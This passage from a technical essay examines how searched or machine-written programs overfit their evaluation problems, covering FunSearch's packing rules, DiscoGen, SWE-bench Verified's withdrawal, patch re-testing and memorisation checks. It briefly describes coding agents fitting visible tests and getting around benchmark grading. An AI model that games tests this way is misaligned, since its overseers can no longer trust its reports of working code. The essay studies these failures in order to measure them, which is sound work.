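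The experiments with growing numbers of tasks support the argument about variety. When Kirsch, Raventós, Wurgaft and their colleagues trained transformers on more tasks, the models relied less on stored tasks and more on the examples in their input. Yin and colleagues' results support the argument about simplicity, because their penalty had this effect without any change to the tasks, though it worked well only when applied to selected weights. None of these experiments tested whether one training problem could be enough.

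These experiments also don't show that any network learned to search. Ridge regression can be solved with a fixed formula. The fact that the transformer's predictions match those of ridge regression doesn't show how it calculates them. MAML does optimize on each new task, but only because its designers built in gradient descent.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, longer training on the same tasks moved networks back towards recall. This differs from the toy model, where the size of P doesn't affect whether the routine is worth building, as long as the outer search has enough resources for it. The networks probably returned towards recall because each task can benefit from only a limited amount of tuning, which a long enough training run can provide for every task.

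The other studies don't test the argument. Oh and colleagues required their network to be an update rule, so the outer search could not select between storing responses and learning from experience. Klein and colleagues trained their transformers to imitate optimizers, so any search-like behaviour could have been copied from the optimizers' runs. Voigt and colleagues measured whether the network found a correct program, which doesn't show whether it searched for one.

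## Re-testing algorithms written by language models

The transformers trained by Kirsch, Raventós and their colleagues stopped relying on recall only after training on thousands of tasks. When a language model writes a solver, the search usually scores it on far fewer problems, often between five and about a hundred. The model's knowledge of algorithms may partly make up for the small number of problems, but the highest-scoring program can still depend on features those problems share. Because the program is ordinary code, other researchers can test it on problems its inventors never tried.

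### How FunSearch writes a packing rule

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, one of the best-known searches of this kind, in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies a scorer and a skeleton, a program complete except for one function. FunSearch keeps a database of versions of this function, divided into populations. In each round it draws two versions from one population, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt with the better one last. A language model then writes a new version. FunSearch runs it on a fixed set of inputs, combines the scores (for example, by averaging them), and adds the version to the database unless it crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid answer. From time to time FunSearch clears the worse half of the populations and restarts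 each with a good program from one of the others. The published results took around a million samples from the model.

One application was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin with enough room before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The evolved function scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The search started from Best Fit, a classic heuristic (a quick rule that gives good answers but not always the best ones). Best Fit scores each bin as −(space left in the bin − size of the item). If an item of size 30 arrives and three bins have 35, 50 and 100 units of space left, their scores are −5, −20 and −70, so the item goes into the first.

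According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, searching for programs instead of answers lets the search handle large cases of structured problems, because a program can be much shorter than the answer it produces. Another of their problems is to find the largest possible set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. FunSearch found a set of 512 such vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Writing them out takes about 6,500 bits, but a short function generates them all. Searching for programs therefore favours answers with short descriptions, and choosing shorter programs for the prompts strengthens this bias.

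### Ten packing rules on 6,064 instances

The bin-packing results came from a narrow range of instances (individual problems). In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. One of those two came from the system's full version (EoH), which evolves plain-language descriptions along with the code, and the other from a version that evolves only code (EoC). Sim and colleagues left out two datasets that matched the instances used in the searches.

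The re-test used three measures. The main one was the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. The other two were a score that is higher when bins are well filled and the share of instances on which a rule did at least as well as every other rule.

Best Fit had the lowest excess overall, and on ten of the 12 datasets no rule beat it. In the median dataset, it matched or beat every other rule on 92% of instances, compared with 50% for EoC, the best evolved rule on this measure. One FunSearch rule came second overall and EoC came fourth. EoC was also the best rule on a dataset whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, the same family of skewed curves as its training data. Another FunSearch rule beat all the others on one dataset but ranked near the bottom overall. The hand-designed rule Next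 Fit, which keeps only one bin open, also did poorly, coming ninth.

A third FunSearch rule, evolved on Weibull items, came last on every dataset. The table compares its excess with Best Fit's, first on instances like those it evolved on and then across the whole suite.

| Rule | Weibull, 1,000 items | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items | The 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 4.63% | 4.14% | 4.00% | 5.85% |
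| FunSearch's Weibull rule | 3.66% | 0.69% | 0.37% | 113.21% |

The Weibull columns suggest why the rule fails elsewhere. Ten times as many items need about ten times as many bins, so 0.37% of the bins for the longer sequence is about as many as 3.66% for the shorter one. The rule therefore wastes roughly the same number of bins however many items arrive, while Best Fit's waste grows with the sequence. That fixed waste matters little over 10,000 items but makes the rule perform very poorly over 100, and several of the benchmark datasets have sequences of 100 to 500 items.

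A later test fits this explanation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*EoH-S*, 2025) ran FunSearch's published rule on Weibull instances with a bin capacity of 500, so each sequence needs fewer bins. The rule's excess was 62% with 1,000 items and 12% with 10,000, compared with 1.2% and 0.5% for Best Fit. But the fixed waste can't be the whole explanation, because the rule also came last on the Weibull dataset in Sim and colleagues' suite, where each sequence has a million items.

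The rule that came second overall looks much more like a memorised table. It is a list of about ten thresholds for the space left over after an item goes in. A very tight fit gets the highest score, a gap of up to 9 units gets 0.9, and any gap much above 20 gets 0.99. This scoring avoids small gaps that are hard to fill. In datasets where bins hold thousands of units, most gaps are above the last threshold, so most bins tie and the item goes into the earliest one, as in the classic First Fit rule. The thresholds were useful on the training distribution, where the rule's excess was as low as 2.5% against Best Fit's 4.9%, and did little harm elsewhere.

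The list of thresholds transferred well, but the Weibull rule transferred badly. A length penalty would have favoured the Weibull rule, because it is a formula of only a few lines. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems.

Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the evolved rules, using five new instances from each rule's training distribution. This changed the excess over the whole suite by 2.5% or less. But on one dataset like those it had evolved on, the threshold rule's excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit's. Five instances may be too few to choose ten thresholds, or the tuning software may have missed good values.

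In another experiment, the researchers evolved 900 new instances, 100 for each of nine rules, so that each rule beat all the others on its own 100. All the item sizes came from the distribution used to develop two of the FunSearch rules. Those two were now the most reliable. On instances where another rule did best, they came within 1% of the best result 28% and 20% of the time, compared with 12% for Best Fit. The rule that reached 28% had ranked near the bottom on the 12 datasets, so it generalized to new sequences of familiar items but not to other kinds of items.

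### Hidden datasets in DiscoGen

Sim and colleagues had to assemble their test after the searches were over. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, software that generates tasks with the test built in. In each task, a language-model agent writes part of a machine-learning algorithm. For example, the agent might develop a loss function while training image classifiers on two datasets. DiscoGen then tests the function by training a classifier with it on a third dataset, which it reveals only after the agent has finished.

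The number of tasks is large because the parts can be combined freely. With m parts that an agent may rewrite, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, a field of machine learning has

6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

tasks. The 6 comes from three possible goals and two kinds of starting code. At least one part must be open to change, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 choices. Each dataset is known, hidden or unused, and the last factor counts the arrangements with at least one known and one hidden dataset. Predicting greenhouse gases, with two parts and four datasets, has 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. The total over 14 fields is about 99 billion, but one field supplies 98% of them, and many tasks differ only in how they divide the same datasets.

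Goldie and colleagues compared three open models from 2025 on a small subset, DiscoBench. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise how often each competitor beats the others. The baseline is the unmodified standard code.

| | Runs with a valid result | Rating on known datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
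| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

Goldie and colleagues report that the agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets, and they see signs of meta-overfitting in the ratings. The baseline's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 grew from 98 points to 146, which raised its expected share of wins from about 64% to 70%. This evidence is modest, because GPT-OSS moved in the opposite direction and each other model's two ratings have overlapping 95% intervals. Some failed runs show overfitting more directly. Besides syntax errors, a frequent cause of failure was code that fitted only the known datasets, such as code with the dimensions of their data hard-coded.

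The same paper varies the number of tasks while keeping the amount of tuning fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times, based on the agent's results. In one run all 30 revisions used the same task, and in others they used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The table shows how the agent then did on DiscoBench. "New fields" are areas of machine learning that Goldie and colleagues excluded from the tuning.

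| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar fields, known datasets | Familiar fields, hidden datasets | New fields, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The rating on hidden datasets rose with each increase in the number of tuning tasks. The instructions also shifted from advice about particular tasks to general principles of machine learning. In the new fields, the improvement was small, and the intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. Selecting instructions by their results on the known datasets alone would have favoured those tuned on five tasks, which were 89 points worse than the best on the hidden datasets. The search for Lion had shown the same weakness.

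### Looking for instances where a rule fails

Adding training problems helps only if they include the kinds on which a rule does badly. An average over random instances can hide a rare failure, so Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues search for failures deliberately in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025). Their system, Robusta, improves a rule that Microsoft has used to route traffic through a computer network. The rule sends each small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the large ones. It does badly when many small demands fill a link that a few large ones need.

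An analyzer program compares the rule with the best possible routing and finds groups of inputs on which the rule does much worse. A language model turns the differences into suggestions, and a FunSearch-style loop writes a separate rule for each group. For the crowded links, the new rule reversed the order and routed the large demands first.

Karimi and colleagues measured each rule's worst shortfall from the best routing over 1,500 held-out inputs. The worst shortfall was 0.5% of the original rule's for Robusta's rules and 14% for the rule FunSearch produced, about 28 times as much. The running times were similar. The comparison covers the whole system on one small network with 20 nodes, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the search for failures. When they applied a new rule unchanged to a network of 196 nodes, the worst shortfall fell only from 46% to 27%.

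The method resembles the counterexample loop in program synthesis, but it doesn't search for new failures in each new rule. The analyzer needs a mathematical model of the rule it examines, and Karimi and colleagues had one only for the original rule. Throughout the search, they therefore used the inputs on which the original rule had failed. A new rule could have a weakness that none of those inputs reveals.

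### Sets of rules

Another remedy is to stop looking for one rule that suits everything. EoH-S, the system that Liu and colleagues introduced, evolves a set of ten rules and scores the set by its best member on each instance:

F(H) = (1/m) Σᵢ min_{h ∈ H} fᵢ(h)

H is the set of rules, m is the number of instances, and fᵢ(h) is the excess of rule h on instance i. Suppose rule A has an excess of 2% on one instance and 10% on another, rule B has the reverse, and rule C has 5% on both. A search for a single rule returns C, which has the lowest average excess, while a search for a pair returns A and B, which together score 2% because only the lower excess on each instance counts.

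Liu and colleagues evolved sets of rules on 128 Weibull instances with a bin capacity of 100 and tested them on larger bins. With 10,000 items and a capacity of 500, the excess was 0.10%, compared with 0.50% for Best Fit and 0.38% for the ten best rules from a FunSearch run on the same instances. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the evolved sets produced routes through 50 cities that were 4.0% longer than a strong solver's, compared with 7.9% for the ten best rules from the older EoH.

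The gains were smaller on the kind of varied benchmark that Sim and colleagues used. On four of five bin-packing datasets, EoH-S improved on the next-best set by 0.2 percentage points or less. On the fifth, it reduced the excess from 13.8% to 9.5%. Trying ten rules and keeping the best result is easy when planning a route, but it is impossible in online packing because it would mean packing the whole sequence ten times, and each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives.

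### New instances during the search

A set of rules can specialise only in the kinds of instance included in the search. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) therefore evolves the instances along with the rules. It takes two rules that do well on different kinds of instance and looks for new instances on which one clearly beats the other. It stores these instances in a grid according to features such as how the cities are spread out, and keeps the best rule found for each cell.

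Gungordu and colleagues ran every search on travelling salesman instances with 50 cities. When GPT-5-nano was the model and the best of five rules was used, MOSAIC's routes were 5.0% longer than the optimum at that size, and EoH-S's were 5.5% longer. With 200 cities, the figures were 11.0% and 14.1%, so MOSAIC's advantage was larger than at the training size.

Results on the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, show the weakness that MOSAIC was designed to correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the best of five rules from an earlier method, PathWise, fell 0.168% short of the optimum at the training size of 100 items, compared with 0.259% for a simple greedy rule. With 500 items, the greedy rule did better, falling 0.135% short compared with 0.153% for the PathWise rule. MOSAIC beat the greedy rule at both sizes.

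The new instances explain only part of this. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original travelling salesman instances throughout, the average excess rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. When they replaced the grid with a single population of rules, it rose to 13.12%. Keeping specialists that would lose on average therefore mattered more than adding new instances. The researchers didn't test bin packing.

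### Evolution across several problem types

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, test transfer to problems with different rules. One experiment involves planning delivery routes with four optional constraints, such as delivery time windows or a limit on route length. Their system, MECo, evolves route-planning rules on four versions of the problem, each with one constraint. It then combines rules from different versions and selects four that complement one another. The 12 test versions have either no optional constraints or at least two.

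On these versions, MECo's routes had an average length of 22.11, 2% shorter than the 22.55 of the strongest of eight other methods. Results varied by about as much between the three runs of each method. On a similar set of factory scheduling problems, the improvement was about 1% and the runs were more consistent. MECo's routes were also 1.3% shorter on the four familiar versions, so its advantage may come largely from better search in general rather than better transfer.

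Stronger evidence comes from adding MECo's way of combining tasks to two existing methods, EoH and ReEvo. Over ten runs each on the scheduling problems, this significantly improved both methods' results on new and familiar versions. Every result comes from whichever of four rules did best on the version being tested, so a user would have to try all four to get it.

### When the known inputs are all that count

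Fitting the given inputs is sometimes the whole purpose. Until 2022, Google ran a programming contest called Hash Code, in which teams received the inputs to a hard optimization problem and were scored only on the quality of the answers they submitted. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) wrote a simple program for each problem and used FunSearch to evolve the function that guides the program's choices. They evolved a separate function for each input. The results would have placed in the top 1% in all eight qualification rounds, and ahead of the winning team in five. The language model may have seen solutions to these past contests during training, although the prompts didn't describe the contest problems.

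One problem was to assign rides to a fleet of self-driving cars. On one input, two hours of evolution raised the score from 3.5 million to 11.7 million, mainly by letting cars wait for a passenger and choosing rides that start nearby. Both ideas would help on other inputs. A much longer search added another 5%, using code full of specific numbers, such as a bonus of 20,000 points that applies only before time 3,600 or after time 20,900. Such numbers would clearly be overfitting in a program meant for other cities. They did no harm here, because nobody was going to run the function on another input, and Veličković and colleagues don't claim it would work on one.

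They also tried a contest from AtCoder, a Japanese competition site that keeps its inputs secret but publishes how it generates them. The evolved function scored 541,173 on the 150 inputs they generated for the search. Using 1,500 new inputs, they estimated that it would score about 528,000 on a fresh set of 150, or 2.4% less. They had also made the surrounding program faster and let it choose the best of several settings for each new input, so the true gap is probably larger. Even so, the estimated score would have ranked between 9th and 17th.

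The two contests differ in whether anyone will use the program on inputs that the search did not score. Nobody will in Hash Code or the search for 512 vectors, so the score is the result. In AtCoder and bin packing, the program will be used on other inputs, so its score on the search's inputs is only an estimate, and it needs a test on new inputs like those it will be used on.

Someone with enough time can avoid relying on that estimate by running a new search for every new input. The evolved function then doesn't have to generalize, but the search still has to work on each new input and be worth its price. Sim and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. That may be reasonable for laying out a data centre, but running a new search for each input is no use for online packing, because the full input is known only after the last item is in its bin.

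## Repair tools and coding models on real software

Programmers check code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one. A tool that fixes bugs can use the same tests to score its fixes. But tests cover only some inputs, so a program can overfit them, as some of FunSearch's packing rules overfitted their training instances.

### Automated repair in 2015

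*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used held-out tests to evaluate GenProg and TSPRepair, two tools that repair C programs. Both delete pieces of a faulty program or copy pieces from elsewhere in it, and stop when the result passes every test they were given. GenProg evolves combinations of changes, while TSPRepair tries single changes at random. Both tools are now dated because language models can write new code instead of rearranging old code, but the experiment was unusually well controlled.

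The researchers collected 956 faulty versions of six short programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment's requirements, and software generated most of the second by looking for inputs that exercise every branch of a model solution. In the main experiment, the tools used the instructor's tests, and the researchers kept the second set for evaluation.

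For 62% of the 762 programs in this experiment, GenProg produced at least one patch (a change to the code) that passed the tests it was given. TSPRepair did so for 57%. The median GenProg patch passed 83.3% of the held-out tests, and the median TSPRepair patch passed 67%. Patches passed fewer held-out tests when the tools had only part of the instructor's test set. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

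Patches overfitted even when the tests covered every branch. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two sets, patches built on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests. One program had to return the median of three numbers. One of GenProg's patches made it return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, apart from a few cases that an earlier line handled. Only one of the six generated tests (2, 0, 1) had a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happened to be the median. The patched program passed all six, but it returned 8 for the input 6, 2, 8. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's faulty version had failed only one.

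That wrong rule is very short, so a length penalty would not have removed it. Simplification helped Helmuth and colleagues' evolved programs, but stripping unnecessary changes from GenProg's patches made no measurable difference to their results on held-out tests. TSPRepair's patches, which are all single changes, did worse than GenProg's.

The students overfitted too, although they could see only how many tests they had passed. On the held-out tests, their fixes did slightly better than GenProg's by the median but slightly worse on average.

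### SWE-bench Verified and its withdrawal

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a much harder benchmark, with 2,294 problems from 12 real Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that the project later resolved with a patch. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that patch, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests used to check it. Some of these tests failed before the original patch and passed after it. Others passed both times, and check that the new patch hasn't broken anything else. In 2023, models could solve only the simplest issues.

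Some of the problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score reached 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026.

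One reason was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other flaws.

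The audit covered problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 flawed problems (59.4% of the 138 audited) make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model with no outside information should therefore be very unlikely to score much above 84%.

The other reason was that some of the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task that required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

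OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 described the exact condition that one fix had added, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the problem's ID. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 fixes the models could recall, so these examples don't show how much recall raised the scores.

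The two flaws make each other worse. An over-specific test fails a good programmer who picks a different name for a function, but passes a model that has memorised the original name. For the highest-scoring models, the problems still unsolved are therefore partly a test of memory.

### Three causes of a misleading score

A coding model can pass a problem's tests in ways that won't help it on other problems. If it reproduces a published fix from its training data, its answer may contain details it wasn't given, and its success rate should fall on problems newer than that data. If it writes code to fit the tests it can see, the code will pass those tests but fail hidden tests of the same request. If the hidden tests are weak, a wrong patch can pass them even though the model never saw them, but the patch will fail extra tests.

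A single check therefore can't rule out all three. A recalled fix is usually correct, so extra tests usually won't expose it. A model can't recall the fix for a problem written yesterday, but the tests for that problem may be as weak as those for an old one.

GenProg's patch for the middle number fits the visible tests. A language model that can run the tests while it works can also produce such code, for instance by handling the tested cases separately instead of solving the general problem. This is less likely to explain a high score on SWE-bench Verified, because the tests that decide the score are hidden from the model. But the projects' existing tests are visible, and training that rewards models for passing tests may encourage narrow solutions in general.

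### Re-checking accepted patches

Weak tests are the easiest of these causes to measure, because researchers can add tests and retest the accepted patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing tests on patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

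They then had a language model write tests that gave different results for an accepted patch and the developers' patch. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because an issue may allow more than one solution. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From both checks, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong and that this raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

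One of the wrong patches was for a geometry program that reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developers corrected the check, but the tool's patch disabled it in the situation that the issue described, so the program then accepted imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests did not include any, so they did not detect the fault.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively for weaknesses in the tests. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. They also had it write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 best systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

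Extra tests can be unfair in the same way as the original ones, since the people who write them can see the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 problems by hand and found that 53 had new tests that were too specific to that fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. When they left out the new tests for those 53 problems, the remaining new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

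Some of the other rejections are debatable. In one problem, the developers' patch converted a database password to text, and the new test, which used a numeric password, rejected 25 patches that lacked the conversion. Those patches would fail with a numeric password, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention one. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found that 47% had faulty logic and 35% were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

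The rejection rate depends heavily on which patches and tests a study uses. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that extra tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, or 15.7%. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their collection of 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, about 1%. By their count, UTBoost had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 problems, while their own method did so for 251.

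Weak tests also affect benchmarks designed to make recall less likely. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. The average score fell by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Testing for recall

Researchers can detect recall by withholding information that a programmer would need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

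Some issues mention the file, and a model that knows a project well can often guess it, so comparing o3's accuracy across different sets of issues is more informative. When issues didn't mention a file, o3 identified the right one for 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified, 50% of more recent issues from the same projects, and 47% of issues from other popular projects. General knowledge of the projects can't easily explain the difference between 70% and 50%, although the files may also be harder to guess in newer issues.

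Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before a fix and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly for 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so for 11.7%. Some fixes are only a line long and may be easy to predict from the code above them. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so these rates can't be compared with rates on unfamiliar problems.

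A model can also match the published fix without having memorised it, by copying the solution from the issue. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier review of 251 patches from a system based on GPT-4, in which the issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. Copying raises the model's score but won't help with issues that only describe a symptom.

None of this shows how much a model relies on memory when it is given the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For instance, Django's class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

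| Model | Problems | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 from SWE-bench Verified with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issues caused little or none. The models also needed more steps, and spent most of the extra ones looking for the right code. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch.

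The last row is a check on whether the disguise simply makes problems harder. The check is small because 17.3% of 110 is only 19 solved problems. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer problems would be four or five, few enough that random variation could mask it.

The drop of 6 to 14 points that Chen and colleagues measured includes both remembered fixes and familiarity with famous projects. A model that knows where Django keeps its database code will work faster on any Django issue, including a new one. That knowledge is useful to people who work on Django but won't carry over to a company's private code.

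### The reply from newer and less exposed problems

Recalled fixes and weak tests can't account for most of the progress since 2023. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the problems whose fixes a model had probably seen. It first checked whether the model could complete unusual pieces of a project's code, a sign that the project was in the model's training data. It then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method identified such problems well.

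The leading system on SWE-bench Verified solved 394 of the 500 problems (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained after the filter (74.7%). The ten best systems' scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original value. Among the best systems for each model, the fall shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 system to 5.2% for a 2025 system. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalize better.

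The effect was larger on harder problems, those that would take a programmer one to four hours, where each of the ten scores fell by more than 20%. But only 25 or fewer of these problems remained after the filter, so a few successes can change a score a lot. The filter also keeps only problems whose fixes had disappeared from the code by the time the training data ended, and these may be harder or easier than the rest for other reasons. The model may still have seen some of the fixes in older copies of the code.

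Systems can also fail on bugs whose fixes they saw in training. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 problems that all ten systems failed, although the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of them, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen quickly as well. OpenAI recommended it in February as a replacement because models showed fewer signs of recall there and none could reproduce a complete fix. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

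The audit's figures suggest that part of the 80.3% needs another explanation. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the problems to be broken. For 9.4%, the main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete fixes, which makes a problem easier. The other 24.7% mostly had faults that make a problem harder, such as tests for unstated requirements. A model that solved every problem outside this second group would score 75.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least a fifth of the group too. It may have guessed or recalled what the tests required.

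*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 problems and blocked ways in which agents could get around the grading. The strongest systems now solve almost all of the corrected version, so broken tests and grading tricks are unlikely to explain their high scores. The systems may still be recalling solutions, because the public projects and their fixes are older than the models.

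Problems newer than a model are a cleaner test because the model can't have recalled their fixes. In Chen and colleagues' check, GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 such problems (17%), far below its 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Recall may not explain the whole gap, since the two sets may differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small, cheap model, so its score is weak evidence of how the strongest systems would do on the same problems.

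### What users cannot see when training data are secret

Developers who use a coding model can see whether its patches work in their own project. Patches that work are good evidence that the model is useful there, however it produced them. They don't show whether the model generated a new fix or reproduced a memorised one, because both can lead to the same code. The difference matters when developers move to a project unlike anything public.

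Comparing a patch with the published fix doesn't settle whether the model memorised the fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that on its test-writing tasks, successful answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similarities of only 0.10 and 0.08 to the reference solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

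Dates help only if they are accurate, and a company may not publish its model's training cutoff. Where the cutoff was missing, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release. Testing on private code rules out recall of a published fix, but a public project may have had the same bug, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can search the training data for it.

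Only a model's developer can find out what the model could have done without a particular fix in its training data, by training it again with that fix removed. Even a full list of the training data would not show this. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for problems that Opus 4.7 showed signs of having memorised, and left them out of its headline scores. Outsiders can't tell how many memorised problems the screening missed.

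## How held-out problems show the gap, and how they wear out

People who run their own outer search can set some problems aside before it starts and use them to measure the generalization gap. These problems wear out with use, because every decision based on a held-out score makes later scores on the same problems less trustworthy.

### Splitting the problems

Suppose a team has 300 problems and wants to find one optimizer. A careful procedure has four steps:

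1. Before any search, divide the problems into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 100 that stay sealed.
2. Run the search several times on the training problems, each time with a different length penalty, such as 0, 0.01 or 0.1 points per bit.
3. Score the best program from each run on the validation problems, without deducting the penalty, and keep the winner. This also settles the size of the penalty.
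4. Run the winner once on the sealed problems. Its training score minus this score estimates the gap.

If the team changes the search in response to a disappointing result, the sealed problems become validation problems, and the next version needs a new sealed set.

It also matters how the team divides the problems. Suppose the problems are delivery routes in 30 cities, with ten routes in each. A random split puts routes from nearly every city into all three groups, so a program that has stored each city's fastest roads does well on all three. If the team assigns whole cities to groups, the stored roads are useless on the sealed problems. The random split is good enough for a firm that will only deliver in those 30 cities, but a firm that plans to expand needs the split by city.

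In DiscoGen, tuning on 30 tasks instead of one raised an agent's rating on hidden datasets by 102 points in familiar fields but only 41 in new ones. The gap was more extreme on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

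### How much a score varies by chance

If a program solves a share p of all problems, its score on n independent problems has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a program scores 90% on 100 training problems and 70% on 100 held-out ones, the standard errors are 3.0 and 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 4.6²), or about 5.5 points, so the 20-point gap has a 95% range of roughly 9 to 31 points.

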